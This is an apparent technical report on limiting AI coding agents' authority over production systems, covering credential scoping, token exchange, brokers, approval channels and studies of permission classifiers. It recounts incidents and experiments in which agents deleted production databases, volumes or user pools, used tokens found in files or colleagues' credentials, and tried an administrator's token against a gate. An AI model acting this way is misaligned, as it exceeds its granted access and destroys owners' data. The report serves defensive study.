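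Terraform can also destroy production without any change to its configuration if it has the wrong state file. Grigorev moved to a new laptop in February 2026 and left the state file on the old one. When Claude Code ran Terraform, the plan listed many resources to create, because Terraform had no record that any existed. Grigorev stopped the run partway and asked the agent to delete the duplicates, then copied over an archive from the old laptop. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the old one, and ran `terraform destroy`. The old file listed the course platform's production database, network and servers, so Terraform destroyed them all. AWS restored the database 24 hours later.

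The agent could delete the production platform only because its credentials worked there. Fortune (2026) identified the root cause as a small setup mistake on the new laptop, but that mistake explains the duplicates, not the agent's access to production. Grigorev had put a new website into the same Terraform setup as the platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised keeping them separate. If the new site had been in its own AWS account, and the laptop had held only that account's credentials, the same command would have failed on every production resource, even those listed in the state file.

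### Proposing and applying

A company can split production changes between two identities, one that proposes them and one that applies them. The agent has the first, which can edit the text files and read the current infrastructure. The deployment pipeline has the second, which can make the change. Grigorev now does the second part by hand, reviewing each plan and running the commands.

The pipeline must apply the exact plan that passed review. If it generates a new plan, changes made since the review could alter what it deletes. Terraform can save a plan to a file for this purpose, and it rejects the file if the state has changed since the plan was created. The agent must also be unable to edit the pipeline or approve its own plan. Otherwise, it can use the pipeline's permissions as well as its own.

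The identity that proposes changes needs its own limits, because a Terraform configuration can name a program for Terraform to run while it prepares the plan. If planning uses an administrator's credential, an agent can use such a program to change production without anyone applying the plan. Terraform also reads state files during planning, and these can contain passwords in plain text.

Some plans can go ahead without human review. A program can reject any plan that would destroy a database, a volume or a store of user accounts, and let the rest through. Prisma 8 makes this easier for migrations by labeling each operation as additive, widening, data or destructive. A rule that blocks only operations labeled destructive could still let through a migration that overwrites every value in a column, if Prisma labels it as a data operation.

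Prisma's planned service would also apply migrations to the production database. The agent would hold a token for requesting migrations and never see the administrator's password. This narrows what the agent can do, but if the service runs any migration the agent requests, the agent can still drop a table. The token should only let the agent request a test of the migration, and a separate identity should request the production run.

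### The Supabase database

According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, Claude Opus 5 reset a live Supabase database on 28 July 2026 while repairing a personal project's schema. The entry reproduces the opening of the developer's Reddit post about it. The developer wrote that they had wanted to try Claude Code and that it wiped everything "within 10 mins", which the weaker models used earlier on the project had never done.

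Antipov (2026) retells the post in more detail in a Russian report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am at fault"). The developer had connected the agent directly to the database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems on its own. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a schema. To do this, Prisma empties a disposable "shadow" database and replays old migrations in it. The agent gave Prisma the production database's address for the shadow database.

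Prisma emptied all 22 tables and rebuilt the schema from an outdated folder of migrations. This deleted nearly 130 entries about software tools, along with users and reviews. Two tables were not recreated because the old migrations did not include them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

Antipov says the agent mistook production for a temporary database, but it may have known which database it was using and not known that the command would empty it. People make this mistake too. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi reported running the same command on a Railway database and losing every table, and did not mention an agent. A clearer name for the database might help an agent that has mixed up two environments, but not one that believes it is only comparing schemas.

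A separate Supabase project would have prevented the loss if the agent had held only that project's password, because the worst it could have done was empty a test database. If the agent could still get the production password, a test database would have made the mistake less likely but still possible. The read-only and application roles would each have prevented the loss, since neither owns the tables or can drop them.

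The migration role would not have protected the tables, because it owns them. A developer who wants an agent to repair a live schema would naturally give it that role. The protection here comes from letting the agent propose a migration but not apply it. The agent prepares the migration on a copy, and the pipeline applies it with `prisma migrate deploy`, which, according to Prisma's *About the shadow database*, does not use a shadow database.

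Prisma 8 no longer uses a shadow database, which removes this problem. It also records each database's schema version and rejects a migration written for a different one. Madden presents this check as protection against a wrong connection string, but if staging and production are at the same version, a migration meant for one will run on the other.

### The Cognito user pool

One of the eleven hard-to-reverse episodes that Tang and colleagues found involved Amazon Cognito, an AWS service that stores an application's user accounts in a "user pool". A developer wanted to let users log in without a password. The agent's changes to the Terraform files replaced the pool, and the developer complained that this had destroyed existing user data. The developer then learned from an error that another of the agent's changes would have deleted the pool again. The developer reverted the code, recovered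 the state by hand and told the agent to stop implementing and only plan.

In Cognito, a one-line edit to a login option can accidentally become an instruction to replace every account, because some settings can't be changed without creating a new user pool. AWS's *Updating user pool and app client configuration* lists these settings, including which details users may sign in with and which they must supply. Terraform's AWS plugin guards against one such case. According to its documentation, in a copy from OpenFabr, the plugin ignores the removal of text-message settings "for user data safety", because Cognito would otherwise need a new pool.

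It is unclear from the published episode whether the pool served real customers or who ran the command that applied the change. If it was a production pool, a separate AWS account for testing would have protected it from the agent's first attempt, but the same change might still have reached production later. A test pool holds a few invented users, so replacing it does no visible harm. The new login would work, the test would pass, and the pipeline would then apply the same files to production and delete the real accounts. A test would catch this only if it created a user before the change and checked afterwards that the user was still there.

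Database roles and private networks would have made no difference, because replacing a user pool is a control-plane operation. Separating who proposes a change from who applies it could have prevented the loss, if someone had read the plan or a program had rejected any plan that destroys a user pool. The developer noticed the second deletion in time, but a program would have been more reliable. A reviewer could miss one dangerous line in a plan that may run to hundreds of lines, especially when the request was only about logging in.

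## Agent identity, delegated authority and custody of secrets

Separating staging from production works only if the agent cannot obtain a production credential, and on an ordinary developer's laptop it usually can. A coding agent started in a terminal runs under the developer's own user account and, unless something restricts it, can read every file the developer can, including saved cloud logins, the keys that open remote machines, and the settings files where projects keep their tokens. It also inherits the terminal's environment variables, which developers often use to pass passwords to programs. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on this default. It makes authorisation optional and recommends that tool servers that communicate with the agent locally take their credentials from the environment.

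Ambient authority is authority that a program can use because of where it runs or who started it, without anyone granting it for the task. PocketOS's agent had ambient authority to read the file that held the token, and therefore to use the token.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's essay *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is the classic account of this danger. It concerns a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

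The compiler recorded statistics in a file called STAT, in a directory called SYSX, so Tymshare had given it a licence to write to files in that directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user entered the name BILL, which was a file in SYSX that held Tymshare's billing records. The operating system let the compiler open BILL because of the compiler's licence, and the debugging output overwrote the records.

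The user was not authorized to write to BILL. Hardy argued that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", its licence and its user, and could not specify which to use for each file. A confused deputy is a program that carries out one party's request using authority it received for another purpose. *Confused Deputy*, a University of Texas lecture, attributes the problem to "too much ambient authority".

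Making the compiler reject certain file names would not have worked well, since SYSX held other sensitive files and some users might have had good reason to write there. Tymshare instead let programs "switch hats", or choose which authority to use, so the compiler could open the user's file with only the user's authority. Some programs soon needed more than two sets of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorise their holder to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to BILL would have no capability for BILL to pass.

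A deployment pipeline is a confused deputy if it uses an administrator's credential to run whatever an agent has written in the pipeline's files. An agent that follows a planted instruction is also a confused deputy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation, in which untrusted text causes an agent to act with the user's authority.

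PocketOS is a less clear case. Nobody tricked the agent, but Hardy's diagnosis does not require a trick, and the agent did use a token meant for managing domains to delete a volume. Two other differences matter more. Tymshare's operating system applied the compiler's licence automatically, whereas the agent chose the token itself, so requiring it to choose a credential would not have helped. And Tymshare's user got the compiler to do something the user could not do alone, while Crane could have deleted the volume at any time. The incident is better described as an overeager use of ambient authority.

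Hardy's remedy would still have been useful. The agent's request named the volume with an identifier and authorised the deletion with a separate token, so the token worked on whichever volume the agent named. A capability for the staging volume would have worked only on that volume. It would have saved PocketOS's data if the agent had sent the wrong identifier and could not reach a broader token, but not if staging and production shared a volume.

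### Acting as the user, as itself or on the user's behalf

An agent can act as the user, as its own principal, or on behalf of the user with both identities recorded. Suppose any employee can ask a company's infrastructure agent for help. The company has authorised the agent to restart any service and delete old volumes. A junior developer may restart only staging services, and an administrator may do anything.

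| The agent acts | What it can do for the junior developer | What it can do for the administrator |
|---|---|---|
| As the user | Restart staging services | Anything |
| As its own principal | Restart any service, delete old volumes | Restart any service, delete old volumes |
| On behalf of the user | Restart staging services | Restart any service, delete old volumes |

If U is the set of permissions the user holds and A is the set the agent holds, the agent's effective permissions in the three rows are U, A and U ∩ A, respectively. In the first row, the agent can do as much damage as its most privileged user. In the second, the agent is a confused deputy, because the junior developer can ask it to delete a volume that the developer has no right to delete.

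The arrangements also differ in how easily the company can revoke the agent's access. If the agent uses an employee's own credential, revoking that credential also locks out the employee and any scripts that depend on it. The company can disable a separate agent principal without affecting anyone else. Microsoft advises companies to rehearse shutting agents down and to make sure that doing so invalidates the agents' tokens.

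When an agent uses a user's identity, the provider's log names only the user, so an investigator cannot tell whether the person or the agent deleted a volume. If the agent uses only its own identity, the log does not show who asked for the deletion. Microsoft recommends recording the agent, the role it used, the user it acted for, the resource and the action, with an identifier that links each tool call to its effect in other systems. Microsoft warns that an investigation can stall even when logs exist if there is no clear decision about whose identity the agent uses.

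When a person has requested the work, it is usually best to record both the person's identity and the agent's. An agent that starts on a schedule or in response to an alarm has no user to represent, so it needs its own principal with narrow permissions.

### How token exchange works

OAuth has a standard method for obtaining a token that records both identities, known as RFC 8693. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, call it "impersonation" when the agent is indistinguishable from the user and "delegation" when it keeps its own identity. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a domain. Delegation could work as follows:

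1. The developer signs in and receives a token. This is the subject token, and it can include a `may_act` entry that names the agent as someone who may act for the developer.
2. The agent has a token that identifies it, the actor token.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, and states which service it wants to call and which scope it needs.
4. The authorisation server checks that both tokens are valid and that its policy lets this agent act for this developer.
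5. It issues a new token, which the agent presents to the domain service.

The contents of the new token might be:

```
sub:    developer@example.com      (the user)
act:    { sub: coding-agent }      (the agent)
aud:    domain-service             (where the token works)
scope:  domains:add
exp:    ten minutes after issue
```

The standard leaves much of the protection to whoever runs the authorisation server. If the agent leaves out the actor token, only impersonation is possible. Even with an actor token, the server need not record the agent in the new token. The standard also does not require the server to limit the new token to permissions that the user and the agent both have, so the company has to write that policy.

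An agent can also request too much access at once. If it requests three scopes at four services, it is requesting every combination, or twelve kinds of access. Jones and colleagues advise keeping requests narrow, particularly in the number of services.

Revoking the original token does not automatically revoke tokens obtained from it, because each exchange is a one-time event. If a company cancels a developer's sign-in at 10:05, a one-hour token that the agent obtained at 10:00 may still work until 11:00. Jones and colleagues also warn that, if the server does not authenticate the program requesting an exchange, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others. An agent that finds a token in a file could exchange it in the same way.

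If the agent passes work to a subagent, another exchange can record the subagent as the current actor and place the agent inside that entry as history. The service must ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request, so a rule in the domain service that bars the first agent from production would not bar its subagent. The authorisation server has to include that limit in the subagent's own token.

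### Narrowing a credential for a subagent

Macaroons let an agent narrow a credential without contacting the service that issued it. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes them as bearer credentials to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats. A macaroon relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Someone without the key can neither produce the code nor recover the key from it.

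In the paper's example, a storage service has a secret key K and divides its data into numbered chunks. The service creates the first code from a random number, and each caveat produces another:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  random number)          all chunks
s1 = HMAC(s0, "chunk ∈ {100..500}")   any operation on chunks 100 to 500
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation == read")    only reading chunks 100 to 500
```

A macaroon contains the random number, the caveats and only the latest code. Suppose an agent holds the macaroon with s1 and delegates reading the data to a subagent. The agent adds the second caveat, computes s2 and gives the subagent the new macaroon. To remove that caveat, the subagent would need s1, which it cannot compute from s2. When the subagent sends a request, the service recomputes the codes from K, checks that the last one matches the code in the macaroon, and verifies that the request satisfies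 every caveat.

Adding a caveat can never widen access, because every caveat must hold. A caveat that allows access until Friday has no effect if an existing one ends access on Monday. Caveats can also require fresh proof from another service, such as proof that a particular user is logged in.

The service must support macaroons and be able to interpret the caveats, and few customers can choose whether it does. Neil Madden's 2024 slides, also titled *Macaroons*, list the lack of a formal standard as a reason not to use them. The narrower credential is also pointless if the subagent can read the parent's broader one. If both agents run in the same terminal, under the same account and with the same files, the subagent may be able to copy the macaroon with s1 and use it instead of the one it received.

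### The credential broker

A company can avoid giving its agents reusable secrets at all. A credential broker is a separate service that holds the secrets and makes calls for the agent. In the PocketOS case, adding a domain could work like this:

```
Agent to broker:    add domain "book.example.com" to the production web service
Broker:             checks which agent is asking and whether policy allows it
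Broker to Railway:  sends the request with the real token
Broker to agent:    returns the result, without the token
```

A broker lets a customer impose limits that the provider does not offer. On Railway, for example, a broker could hold a broad token and refuse every operation except domain changes. Railway's API puts the operation's name inside the request, so the broker must inspect the request's contents. If it checked only that the request was going to Railway, it would let through a volume deletion.

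Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* proposes giving the agent very short-lived tokens. One component decides whether to grant access but holds no secrets, and another issues tokens only on signed approvals from the first. An attacker who takes over the deciding component therefore gets no credentials from it.

In Hartman's example, an agent needs to read performance figures from AWS, query a database, create a ticket and send a message. It asks for access at each step instead of holding four long-lived credentials. The AWS token lasts 60 seconds and can only read those figures, so anyone who steals it cannot use it to reach the database. Each token is also tied to the agent's cryptographic key, so a copied token is useless without that key. Destructive requests would still need a stricter policy, because a deletion can finish before a short-lived token expires.

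Brokers also create a risk by concentrating secrets. Hartman cites the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a program that many companies use to hold API keys and pass requests to language models. The attackers collected credentials affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. Hartman uses the attack to argue for brokers with short-lived tokens, but a broker that stores long-lived credentials is a similar target.

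### An evaluation of one broker

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), Kenney, Ahmadi and three colleagues, who all work for Corvic AI, tested the company's product, Corvic Security Vault. On 27 September 2026, they ran two experiments in the product's sandbox, where code chooses a connection to an outside service and the vault adds the credential to the code's requests.

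In one experiment, code that held no credential made a request through a connection to GitHub and received an authenticated reply. The same code then contacted services that send back whatever they receive, and no credential appeared in the replies. A request to OpenAI's API failed for lack of a credential. The successful GitHub request matters because a sandbox with no network access would also have leaked nothing.

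Across both experiments, all 16 security checks gave the expected result. The checks included searches for secrets in environment variables and twelve common file locations, and attempts to reach the addresses from which cloud servers obtain their own credentials.

In the second experiment, an authenticated request to FRED, an economic data service, failed because the vault was set to put the key in a request header and FRED expected it elsewhere in the request. Kenney and colleagues reported this as a configuration failure that disclosed nothing. The failure weakens part of the evidence, because the search of common file locations took place only in this experiment, where no request had shown that the vault was supplying a working credential.

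The result is good evidence that, in one configuration, the product can keep a secret out of the places tested. Kenney and colleagues ran a fixed list of checks and did not have an agent or attacker try to extract the secret. They also did not test redirects, which might send a credential to another address, or most of the vault's rules about which requests to allow.

Corvic's employees also rated eight threats with and without the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each scored from 1 to 5. With the vault, the score for a user pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The scores are subjective, but the small second reduction is notable because the employees had an incentive to report a larger one.

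### Stray tokens and harmful requests

A broker controls only the requests that go through it. Four versions of the PocketOS incident show how much this matters:

| What PocketOS has in place | What happens when the agent tries to delete the volume |
|---|---|
| A broker, but the old token is still in a file | The agent sends the old token directly to Railway, which deletes the volume |
| A broker that allows only domain changes, and no other token within reach | The broker refuses |
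| A broker that allows volume deletions for staging repairs but does not check the environment | The broker deletes whichever volume the agent names |
| A broker that allows deletions only in staging | The broker refuses if the agent names a separate production volume, but cannot protect a volume that both environments share |

Some agents in Lim and Neo's tests used a colleague's credential, and they could have bypassed a broker by doing so. A company that installs a broker therefore has to find and revoke old tokens, or run the agent in a workspace that contains none. It can also block the agent's machine from contacting the provider except through the broker, so that a forgotten token can't be used from that machine.

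Hartman suggests planting fake credentials, known as canaries, and cutting off any agent that uses one. This works well for an overeager agent, since using a canary would reveal that the agent is searching for access, but it doesn't help if the agent finds a real token first.

In the third version, the broker works as designed and the secret never leaks, but PocketOS still loses its data. Keeping a secret from an agent does not limit what the agent can do with it through the broker, so the broker's policy has to be as narrow as the scope of a well-restricted token.

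For a company the size of PocketOS, removing old tokens from the agent's workspace takes less work than running a broker and would have interrupted the same chain of events. A broker is more worthwhile when an agent regularly needs access that the provider cannot narrow, such as access to domains on Railway.

### What guidance and standards ask for

In its July 2026 guidance, Microsoft asks companies to give every agent its own identity, a written purpose and a named human owner. The identity should normally stay the same between tasks, while any extra permissions expire when the work ends. Other systems should recheck the agent's permissions at each call instead of trusting the program that coordinates the work.

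AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* describes five levels of maturity. At the lowest, agents use shared keys or long-lived tokens with broad permissions, much like the token at PocketOS. At the second level, each agent has its own role, and at the fourth, tokens also identify the user the agent is acting for. AWS warns against letting an agent assume a user's role, because the agent then has all of that user's permissions for the session and the logs no longer distinguish the agent from the user. It also warns against widening an agent's permissions after every access-denied error without checking whether the agent should have attempted the action.

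The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 rules are stricter for remote tool servers than for local ones. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject any token not issued for it. To call another service, the server must use a separate token instead of passing on the one it received. This prevents a token for a calendar tool, for example, from also working on a database tool.

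The protocol's rule for requesting more access fits less well with least privilege. When an agent's program needs another scope, it should ask for a new token that covers that scope and those it requested earlier. This avoids repeated requests, but an agent on a long task could end up with every scope it has needed. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that the revision mostly clarifies established OAuth practice and introduces no fundamentally new ideas.

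The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not yet decided what to recommend for agents. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* whether an agent's identity details should be fixed or change with each task, and how companies should issue and revoke its keys, among other things. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference notice, reports more than 600 formal responses and a planned demonstration project.

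In November, the NCCoE listed its project *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence") as "Soliciting Comments". The centre had published a summary of the responses but was still gathering views to shape a draft project description. NIST has also started a series of blog posts on agent identity; the second is Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from attackers.

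The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has made more progress on token exchange than on rules specific to agents. RFC 8693, which defines token exchange, is on the IETF's standards track, but Hartman's broker is described in an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit and that has no official standing. Hartman counted more than 20 individual submissions on agent identity and authorisation in 2026, along with three working groups. One submission, McGuinness (2026), *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing standards lack a consistent way to record who is acting for whom across token types. Its first version expired on 1 November 2026. Companies can already use token exchange to record both identities, but they may have to work out with each provider how to represent the agent.

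## Approval before a destructive action

Even when an agent needs permission to delete volumes, its company can require someone else to approve each deletion. Approval means consenting to a specific action while knowing its effects. A developer who tells an agent to "fix staging" hasn't said whether it may delete a volume to do so. Clicking "allow" on a request to delete volume `3d2c42fb-...` isn't approval either, because the ID doesn't show the developer what the volume holds.

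### Approval and confirmation

A confirmation step makes the requester repeat or acknowledge a request, for example by adding a force flag or typing the resource's name. This protects people from slips. An agent can complete the step by itself, so passing it does not mean anyone has consented.

Railway's command for deleting a project offers both kinds of check. Railway documents a `--yes` option, which skips the confirmation question, and a `--2fa-code` option, which supplies a two-factor authentication (2FA) code. Railway's published code shows that if a program runs the command where nobody can answer the question, the command stops with an error that recommends `--yes`. An agent that reads the error can add the flag and rerun the command, but it cannot produce the 2FA code, which the account holder normally reads from a phone.

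In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, a Railway customer describes typing a volume's name into the dashboard's "Destructive Changes" dialog. Typing the name makes a person look at it, but an agent can copy it from a list as easily as it can add a flag.

Confirmation can still catch some honest mistakes. Abdelwahab wrote that an agent often doesn't know the difference between production and staging, or misunderstands it. Suppose Railway's API required each deletion request to name the volume's environment, and rejected any request that named the wrong one. If the later explanation from PocketOS's agent is right, the agent would probably have written "staging", and the API would have refused to delete a production volume. The agent might then have stopped, or corrected the name and tried again, since nobody else had to approve the request.

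A 2FA code comes closer to approval, but it only shows that a person took part. Someone who supplies a code "to finish the repair" may not know that the repair deletes a volume.

### Approval through a separate channel

A separate channel is a route to the approver that the agent cannot read from or write to, such as a phone notification or a page with its own login. If the agent could write to the channel, it could approve its own request. If the agent wrote the description of the action, the approver would see the agent's account of it, including any mistake that led to the action.

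For a volume deletion, an infrastructure provider could run the approval like this:

1. The agent sends the deletion request with its own token.
2. The provider holds the request and replies that it is waiting for approval.
3. The provider looks up the volume in its own records and sends a description to the account's owner.
4. The owner signs in with a credential that the agent cannot reach, and approves or refuses that one request.
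5. The provider checks that the volume still has the same environment and attached services, deletes it, and discards the approval so that nobody can reuse it.

Most approval prompts come from the agent tool, not the provider. They cover only what the agent does through that tool, so a script using the same token would not trigger one. A provider's check applies to every caller. In the experiment where an agent sent seven requests to a destructive address, the agent reported, in a passage Dhuri quotes, that the gate had blocked every credential it tried, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The tool has one advantage in that it has access to the user's request. The provider can identify which environment a volume belongs to but usually can't see the conversation.

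Railway enforces such a check in its dashboard. Abdelwahab explains that when someone commits a destructive change there, Railway's server requires that person to be an administrator and to complete 2FA if they have set it up. PocketOS's agent sent its request to the API, where a token was enough. In January 2026, Railway had let companies require 2FA of every workspace member, but noted that API tokens "remain unaffected" (Railway, 2026). That exemption keeps automated scripts running, but it also covers any agent that holds a token.

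### How carefully people approve

Requiring approval protects data only if the approver refuses harmful actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent accept 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work.

Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would accept them too, so the 97% approval rate is not proof of carelessness. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people read them, but it does not show that they spot dangers, since they may reject a plan because it is badly designed. Many users avoid the prompts altogether. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let shell commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission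 checks switched off.

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when people answer many prompts. To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, knowing that somebody was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier, which reviewed the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. The published counts give this breakdown:

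| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If either the testers or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Some of that decline may be because people who click quickly see more prompts, so they make up a larger share of the testers who got that far.

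Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when it announced it as the default. The testers had no data to lose, so the owner of a production database would probably read the prompts more carefully than they did. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to catch than a deletion that is acceptable for one volume and disastrous for another. The study is good evidence that people miss dangerous commands buried in routine prompts, but much weaker evidence about how they respond to a rare prompt that names a company's live database.

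Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so other differences between the groups could explain the gap. Despite these results, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

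### How the classifier decides

The classifier is part of auto mode, which in version 2.1.283 became Claude Code's built-in starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Read-only actions and others that Anthropic considers routine go ahead without review. A language model checks the rest against more than twenty rules, including rules on irreversible deletion, searches for usable credentials and changes to shared systems.

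The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the first stage blocks an action, the second reviews the same material, writes out its reasoning, and makes the final decision. A blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to step in.

As Anthropic originally described it, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so it cannot argue for an action, and removes tool outputs because they may contain planted instructions. By default, the classifier treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them.

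This design is less reliable when a command contains only an identifier. If the user never mentioned job "abc123", the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that name in a query or invented it. Railway's volume deletion has the same problem because the request contains only a volume ID, as the code in Glama's *volume delete* shows. PocketOS used Cursor, so Anthropic's classifier was not involved. The classifier might have flagged the search for a token, but the deletion request alone would not have shown that the volume was in production.

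Anthropic measured how often the two stages blocked ordinary actions and how often they missed overeager ones. Of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, the first stage would have blocked 8.5%, and the second reduced this to 0.4%, or about 40 actions. But the second stage also raised the miss rate on 52 real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%, or about nine actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, because it contains only those that an employee refused or someone flagged later.

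### Why another test found an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Some requests named one target, while others were as vague as "the stale jobs" in a range of ticket numbers. An answer key listed the targets the agent was allowed to act on.

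The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions that the answer key did not permit, a miss rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions. With auto mode, 32.8% of tasks ended safely and successfully, compared with 29.7% without permission checks.

Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from what each test counted. Of the 253 actions behind the 81%, auto mode allowed 93 as routine without sending them to the classifier, which missed 70.3% of the other 160. The rest comes mainly from the choice of cases. Anthropic collected actions that somebody had recognised as overstepping, while Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Ji and colleagues caution that the two rates are not directly comparable.

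A later experiment suggests that much of the 81% reflects missing information. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on the same 128 tasks. Their automated approvers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions respectively. However, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For instance, the answer key might allow only the user's own files when the request had not said so. Even a careful human would have had to ask to learn of such a rule.

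Yang, Zhou and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its scope, such as files in the development environment that belong to a particular user and project. They resubmitted the recorded actions:

| Approver | Misses before | Misses with stated scope | Permitted actions blocked before | Permitted actions blocked with stated scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
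| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the added sentence, none attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. This is a best-case result because the sentences came from the answer key and listed every limit, whereas a real developer would forget some.

Knowing the task's scope was not enough for approvers when a command gave only its target's ID. In a common test procedure with ten model settings, approvers that knew the scope still missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations. When they could also see the earlier tool outputs, which listed each job's owner and project, they missed 4%. An approver needs to know both the limits of the task and the facts about the target, and a request to delete a volume by its ID doesn't include either.

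### Finding out the effects before approving

The text of a command also doesn't always show what the command will do. For example, `make clean` runs whatever steps a project's own files define under that name. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where it deletes temporary build files in one project, but deletes the source code and its history in another.

A system called Caper first runs each command in an isolated container, after taking a snapshot. It records which files changed, which protected files the command read and which network connections it attempted. A language model compares this record with the user's task. If the model approves the command, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper returns the container to the snapshot. In one test, a user asked the agent to migrate a database with the command `make migrate`, which ran a harmless migration script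 but also dropped three tables. The record showed that the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB, and Caper blocked the command.

Wu and colleagues compared systems on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, each paired with a harmless version. Damage occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and 62.7% with Claude Code's auto mode. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions. Without the record of effects, Caper's approving model blocked 61.8% of them because it couldn't distinguish them from the dangerous tasks.

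Caper can only reverse changes inside its container. A deletion request that reached Railway would take effect outside the container, so Caper's isolation blocks such requests. Before carrying out a control-plane operation, the provider has to work out its effects from its own records.

### Leaving the decision for later

People could avoid repeated prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve every action. For another, a model decided which actions needed approval. The third group set its own rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting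 things and reading private data.

| Scheme | Participants | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Approved a permanent deletion when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 12 of 34 |
| Model chooses what to ask | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 16 of 44 |
| Own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 17 of 29 |

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so participants made most decisions when the agent was about to act, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. Only the difference from the first group remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan could not establish why people with their own rules approved more.

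Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. Almost everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have wanted that call. It is harder to explain in the same way why participants let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. The simulation had no real consequences, though, and the four broad categories may have pushed people towards "ask". For private data, "never" would have blocked every unrequested action without blocking any necessary one, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask".

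In Yan's study, participants who had to approve every action refused far more often than Anthropic's testers did. The studies differ too much to compare directly, but Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, in plain language, and knew their job was to supervise, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, an "ask" rule is no substitute for an explicit denial, because whoever answers the prompt can still approve the action.

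### Which actions merit a prompt

An agent should have to ask for approval before an action if a mistake would be hard to undo and the agent has a legitimate reason to attempt it. If it has no such reason, the company should withhold the permission. Requests to approve harmless actions leave reviewers with less attention for dangerous ones.

| Action | Prompt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read production logs | No | Nothing changes |
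| Delete a volume in a disposable environment | No | The data has no value, provided the credential works nowhere else |
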